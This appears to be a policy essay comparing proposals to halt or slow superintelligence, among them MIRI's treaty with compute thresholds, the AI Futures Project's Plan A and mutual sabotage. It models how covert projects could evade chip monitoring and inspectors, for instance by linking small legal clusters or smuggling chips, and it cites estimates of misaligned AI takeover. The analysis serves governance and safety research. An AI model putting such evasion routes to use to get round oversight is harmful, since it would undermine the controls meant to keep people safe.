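| Activity | Rule | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Over $1.6 million |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | $16,000 to $1.6 million |
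| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Under $16,000 |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in a monitored facility | Over $500,000 to buy |

These limits are far stricter than any existing law. Training DeepSeek-R1 took four times as much compute as the ban allows, and Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet, would have needed a permit. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting them too high could be a fatal mistake. People could still use existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

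Under the chip limit, the owner of a legal, unregistered cluster could secretly do training that requires a permit. At half their top 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only a week to reach 10^22. Eight such clusters, linked over the internet, could pass 10^24 FLOP in about three months, ignoring the efficiency lost by training at a distance. The agreement would rely on other evidence to catch this, including sales records, mandatory reporting, power readings and whistleblowers. Inspectors could also demand access within 24 hours if a member had a credible concern.

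The most controversial part is a ban on research that would make general AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say they dislike the ban but think chip limits would fail without it, because more efficient training would eventually force overseers to monitor home computers.

MIRI admits that it does not yet have a working definition of the banned research. It would place auditors inside companies that used to do such research, much as the US nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at each power station. Leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and MIRI's researcher guesses that progress would fall to about a third of its current rate if the top 500 stopped. Watching 500 people is feasible, but relying on this assumes that people do the research, and AI already does a growing share of it at the leading laboratories.

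Chip limits would do less to stop banned research, because about two-thirds of the innovations in Barnett's study needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. MIRI therefore suggests that inspectors compare the code of every monitored training run with a list of approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of such research. This would make it hard to test a new idea at scale on monitored chips, though not on hidden ones.

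Critics also worry that an agreement this intrusive would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that states could abuse it, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. Their argument depends on how soon superintelligence is expected. Someone who thinks it is decades away would see the agreement as a large and certain loss of freedom in exchange for protection against a distant risk.

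### Members that cheat

The most common objection is that a member, usually assumed to be China, would sign the agreement and then start a secret project. MIRI expects verification to find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. The researcher who wrote MIRI's reply to the objection guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected. Some owners would hide chips before the agreement took effect, and others might modify large numbers of gaming cards.

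Hidden chips also wear out, although MIRI knows of no good estimate of how fast. If 10 per cent failed each year, 500,000 chips would fall to about 174,000 after ten years. A threefold yearly gain in training efficiency would more than offset that loss, so wear would limit a covert project only if the research ban prevented such gains.

MIRI's other answer is the threat of force, which it calls "verification at gunpoint". It argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would threaten to destroy any AI infrastructure that a country refused to open to inspection. It also thinks governments that shared its fears would pay for better monitoring and accept more intrusive inspections than they would today.

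That is a reasonable account of how frightened governments would behave, but the agreement might have to last for decades. A later government could decide that the danger was exaggerated, which would give it a reason to cheat and grounds to doubt that anyone would go to war over a violation. The threat of war is most credible while every member agrees about the danger, but that is also when members have the least reason to cheat.

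Members of a halt agreement would also have to guess what a hidden project could do. Some critics suggest that international authorities run a closely supervised project, using only as many chips as they think a cheat could have. MIRI is undecided. Such a project would resemble the tests that companies run on their own security, but it could also produce the system that the agreement is meant to prevent.

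### Countries and criminals outside the agreement

A coalition that includes the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands would control almost all of the supply of advanced chips. Under MIRI's proposal, the coalition would deny chips to nonmembers and ban imports of their AI services. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring.

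The rules would bar citizens and companies of member states from funding, teaching, hosting or equipping banned research anywhere in the world, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

If these measures failed, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, then to seizing or disabling the hardware, and in extreme cases could destroy it. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and would remain a target if it then raced for superintelligence.

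MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with countries that seek forbidden weapons. These are awkward examples, since North Korea built the bomb despite severe sanctions. The world has lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea, but MIRI believes the world could not survive even one unsafe superintelligence, so MIRI's proposed agreement would have to work better than the one it uses as a model.

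Chip denial is the more persuasive part, because a country without advanced chip factories would probably fall further behind each year. It is less persuasive when an outsider already has a large stock of chips, so MIRI treats membership as vital for every country with very large numbers of advanced chips.

One reader asked MIRI how it would stop a Latin American drug cartel from developing advanced AI, given that cartels have money and smuggling experience and take no part in negotiations. MIRI called this a good case study and a non-trivial problem. It expects coalition governments to crack down on chip smuggling, and it thinks that few researchers have the necessary skills and that most of them would refuse to join a cartel. It disagrees with the reader that the agreement would create a glut of useless chips, because owners could still legally use them to run existing models.

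A training ban would depend heavily on controls against chip smuggling. Aum Shinrikyo's chemical programme cost an estimated $30 million. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, that would buy 960 of them, or 480 if smugglers charged double. Running 480 for 100 days gives about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1. A rich criminal group could therefore exceed the training limit several times over if it could find the chips and the staff. It would still be very far from superintelligence unless somebody found a method that needed much less compute.

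### Plan A's managed slowdown

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a year-by-year story in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Its six authors recommend this course but do not expect events to go this way. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Lawfare that many ambitious plans prove unworkable when somebody writes them out in detail.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They first pause all new training and require anyone who has bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to declare them. Chip factories also declare their sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Companies can keep running existing models, but inspectors install devices in data centres to verify that nobody is training new ones.

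Training resumes in 2030 under joint rules, with almost all AI research made public. Progress comes mainly from adding chips rather than improving algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't withdraw a published method. Development pauses in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and moves cautiously towards superintelligence from 2040.

The rules for chips are less unusual than the discussion about them suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares them with American rules for addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections. The comparison works for paperwork but not for the plan's requirement that chips eventually run software that either the United States or China could use to halt them, since no foreign government can remotely close an American pharmacy.

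Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that you can't test a plan by assuming the political change it needs. He reports that the individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. They also estimate a 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

### How many chips could stay hidden

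Plan A's main estimate of hidden chips begins with sales records. Within a year of the deal, inspectors account for the chips of every company that holds more than 0.001 per cent of the world's compute (about 2,800 H100-equivalents). According to Hamamoto, the scenario assumes that investigators can't trace about 1 per cent of sales to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners had scrapped the chips. Satellite images then help to find half of these chips. Governments offer money and an amnesty to anyone who declares the rest.

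Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gives a slightly different figure in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says inspectors could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent hidden.

Plan A's supplement on covert projects estimates how much AI compute China could secretly collect before the United States had unambiguous evidence. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the American government carries out Plan A's policies well. With 80 per cent confidence, it puts the amount between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone later finds the project.

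The table converts these figures using the scenario's world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.005% to 0.25% | One researcher's guess |
| Plan A's story | 500,000 | 0.25% | Assumed for one version of events |
| Plan A's supplement | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% | Model of a Chinese diversion effort |
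| Plan A's main text | Up to about 2 million | Up to about 1% | Sales records and inspections |
| Astral Codex Ten | 3 million | 1.5% | Summary of the plan's tracking methods |

MIRI's numbers look much lower partly because they don't grow with the stock of AI chips. Half a million chips was about 2.5 per cent of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but would be only 0.25 per cent in 2029. As shares of the stock at the time, the estimates are fairly close, but little independent evidence supports any of them. The AI Futures Project says its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

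MIRI's upper figure seems optimistic given how many chips have been smuggled into China. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025. Even if every legally bought chip and every Huawei chip were accounted for, investigators would have to find about a quarter of the smuggled chips to stay within MIRI's range. They could do that with real help from the Chinese government, but MIRI's estimate is meant to cover a government that is cheating.

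### How fast a hidden project could move

A secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have one four-hundredth of a world stock of 200 million:

500,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent.

In the scenario, about half of the world's chips are used for AI research and development, so the covert project would have one two-hundredth of that half. The AI Futures Project also estimates that the covert project would have about one-thirtieth as much compute as a single leading laboratory had before the deal.

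The project would be large in absolute terms, even though the ratios make it sound negligible. Half a million H100-equivalents is nearly what SpaceX's AI unit had at the end of 2025, and could repeat Grok 4's training run in 12 days. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. That seems right if the concern is whether a cheat could build something dangerous, but the share matters for whether the cheat could get ahead of everyone else.

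Plan A's reason for thinking that the project would be slow is a rule about the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do AI research and rapidly improve their successors. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times less compute would make this process six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same factor applies to every tenfold cut, a project with k times less compute takes

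k^0.78

times as long, because 10^0.78 is about 6. With k = 30, the project is about 14 times slower. Lifland, one of the authors, expects the explosion to take about a year if companies race at nearly full speed. The secret project would then need about 14 years, counting from the point at which AI can automate coding. This agrees with Alexander's report that the team expects hidden chips to take more than a decade to yield a decisive advantage.

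That decade is what makes the plan work, because it gives inspectors time. If they have a 25 per cent chance of finding the project each year, and the years are independent, the chance that they find it within four years is

1 − 0.75^4 ≈ 68 per cent.

Over 14 years it would be 98 per cent. The next table shows how quickly this result stops being reassuring under other assumptions. Apart from the range for the effect of compute, the inputs are illustrative and do not come from Plan A's model.

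| Assumption | Years needed | Finishes undetected at 25% a year | Finishes undetected at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less compute slows progress a lot (8×) | 22 | 0.2% | 10% |
| Central estimate (6×) | 14 | 2% | 23% |
| Less compute slows progress modestly (3.5×) | 6 | 16% | 51% |
| Central estimate, but leaked methods make each chip worth ten | 2.4 | 51% | 78% |

Tripling the number of hidden chips to 1.5 million would cut the central estimate from 14 years to 6, about as much as using the bottom of the range for the effect of compute. A large leak of better methods would cut it more, to a little over two years.

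An average detection rate may also be misleading. Suppose half of all possible projects are careless and inspectors find 45 per cent of them each year, while the other half are careful and inspectors find only 5 per cent. The average in the first year is still 25 per cent, but the chance of detection within four years is 55 per cent, compared with 68 per cent if every project faced the same 25 per cent rate. Over the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, 28 per cent of projects escape instead of 4 per cent, because a project that has already survived several years is probably one of the careful ones.

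Based on its modelling, the AI Futures Project estimates a chance of around 10 per cent that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. It expects detection to improve during the 2030s, especially if researchers develop reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI without exposing private data. Neither is ready, so the estimate for the later years depends partly on future inventions.

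### Leaked methods and automated researchers

Plan A has to limit algorithmic progress because a better algorithm helps a covert project as soon as it becomes known, whereas a lawful data centre doesn't help it. This is in tension with the plan's demand for public research. If laboratories publish nearly everything, a covert project gets their methods without having to develop them and can use its own chips for whatever the laboratories have agreed not to try.

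In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers would probably publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, the possibility Byrnes raised. The reader wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. Others answered that Plan A does slow algorithmic research, and that most past gains worked only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments support the point about scale for language models, but they can't rule out a different kind of AI.

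Secrecy would not solve the problem either. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese inspectors sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an extremely efficient method, and neither could verify that the other was not running it in secret. Keeping the method from the public would still reduce the number of people who could use it, which matters a great deal if the worry is a cult or a criminal gang.

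As a partial solution, the AI Futures Project suggests encouraging methods that help only on very large clusters. These would benefit lawful projects but not hidden ones. Nobody has shown that researchers can steer their discoveries this way, and the group lists it as a question for future work.

AI-run research also weakens oversight. At the earlier estimate of 40 H100s per copy, 500,000 H100-equivalents could run about 12,500 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. If those copies could do most of the research, the project would need far fewer people, leaving fewer who might report it. MIRI's plan to track the top 500 researchers would also help much less, since the project might not need any of them.

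Plan A addresses part of this by monitoring how customers use lawful AI systems, so that a covert project can't rent AI that does expert-level research. This monitoring doesn't cover models the project runs on its own hidden chips. How capable those models are when the deal begins may matter more than the number of chips, which is one reason both groups want to start early. A covert project has to recruit people unless it already has a model that can automate AI research, in which case it needs only chips and electricity.

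### A large lawful stock and the risk of collapse

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, criticises Plan A for accumulating "dry tinder". While the deal lasts, the world keeps building data centres but doesn't use them for the most dangerous research. If the deal breaks down, the owners can quickly switch the data centres to that research.

In the scenario, Hamamoto reports that the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, 300 times the stock at the start of 2029. If the rule about compute and speed also worked in the other direction, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2029 would take about four days. That figure isn't a literal forecast, because experiments take time and other bottlenecks would appear. Still, if the deal collapsed in 2034, governments could have much less time to react than if they had never made it.

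Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would build new data centres where the other could destroy them, the United States in places such as Mongolia and China in places such as Canada. If either side broke the deal, both would lose their chips. The AI Futures Project's later summary for policymakers describes this more simply as self-destruct switches on data centres.

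This threat might deter a deliberate violation, but many agreements fail through disputes in which each side thinks it has complied. The forum essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes before the two countries start destroying each other's most valuable investments. Neither side would want to do that over an ambiguous training run, and if neither would, the threat doesn't protect against small violations that add up.

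AI Futures Project accepts that a version of Plan A could limit the number of chips instead and let algorithms improve more freely. It thinks this might be easier to enforce, and it would leave far fewer chips available for rapid AI development if the agreement collapsed. One participant in the discussion of the original plan guesses that compute limits alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. But better algorithms would then reach covert projects, and the lawful stock of chips meant to keep those projects far behind would be smaller, which would make cheating more rewarding.

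The plan's estimates support Davidson's side of this trade-off. It gives about even odds that the agreement will collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, and around a one in ten chance of a successful covert project. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a collapse needn't end in disaster, but an agreement this likely to fail should be designed to fail safely.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

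*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that states might restrain one another without any treaty. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that sought sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it would hold back. Rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move to cyberattacks on data centres, and bomb them as a last resort.

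Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* describes a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on how the United States might stop China from reaching AGI. Stokes ranks bombing data centres as the last and most dangerous option. He also wants American agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify each step.

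The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in 2025 that this kind of deterrence has an observability problem. Satellites can count data centres, but they would not detect a new algorithm that let a laboratory leap ahead. A rival could then miss a real bid for dominance, or attack a harmless project by mistake.

As with the classifiers that look for hidden training, most alarms would be false if real violations are rare. Suppose a real dash for superintelligence happens in one year out of 50. If intelligence agencies recognise a real one 80 per cent of the time and report a false one in 5 per cent of other years, about a quarter of their alarms are real. A government that bombed on every alarm would attack another nuclear power without cause about three times out of four, but waiting for certainty might mean acting too late.

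Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that states don't need perfect information for deterrence to work, and that spies have many ways to learn what happens inside AI companies. Their reply has some force, because the experts whom IAPS consulted don't expect AI data centres to withstand advanced state attackers. A state considering a secret push to develop advanced AI couldn't be sure that its rivals hadn't already broken in. But a small project in which AI systems did most of the research would give spies fewer people to recruit and fewer messages to intercept.

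An agreement can reduce the problem by making a refused inspection the trigger for a response. Outsiders can easily see that a rival has refused to let inspectors into a declared data centre, but it is very hard for them to tell whether the rival is six months from superintelligence. MIRI's ultimatum relies on this difference. Sabotage then enforces inspection instead of replacing it, and the side that refuses knows in advance what it is risking. The approach still can't deal with undiscovered sites, which nobody can inspect or bomb.

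Sabotage without an agreement looks worse than Plan A, at least in the AI Futures Project's comparison. Hamamoto reports that Lifland gives the United States a 50 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if it sabotages China's progress and uses the extra time for safety, compared with 72 per cent under Plan A and 25 per cent in a race. These are Lifland's rough guesses, and he says he isn't confident in the exact figures. The ordering is plausible because sabotage gains time but also gives China strong reasons to retaliate and to hide what it has left.

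### Groups with no territory

MIRI distinguishes deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial, which makes the forbidden act unlikely to succeed. Deterrence usually works by punishment, which requires a target with something to lose. A state has cities, trade and a government that wants to survive. A drug cartel's leaders own property and want to stay in business, but governments have threatened cartels for decades without eliminating them. A cult that expects the end of the world may have nothing it is afraid to lose.

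A volunteer network is even harder to target. Its computers might be in thousands of homes across friendly countries, and no government would bomb homes in allied countries to stop a training run. Mutual sabotage between states therefore offers almost no protection against such a network, except by making states more careful about what they allow on their own territory. Governments could still arrest any organisers they identified.

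Any large cluster sits in some country, whose government can search the building, cut the power and prosecute the owner. A coalition could hold governments responsible for groups they knowingly shelter, and help governments too weak to act. Most of the burden would then fall on ordinary police, who can act without threatening war. But they would need to find the chips, and a group could stay below any limit that inspectors can realistically enforce.

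Denial works best before a capable model exists, because a raid can stop a training run but can't recover copies of a finished model. Scher and colleagues therefore argue for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous system, since governments would otherwise have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it.
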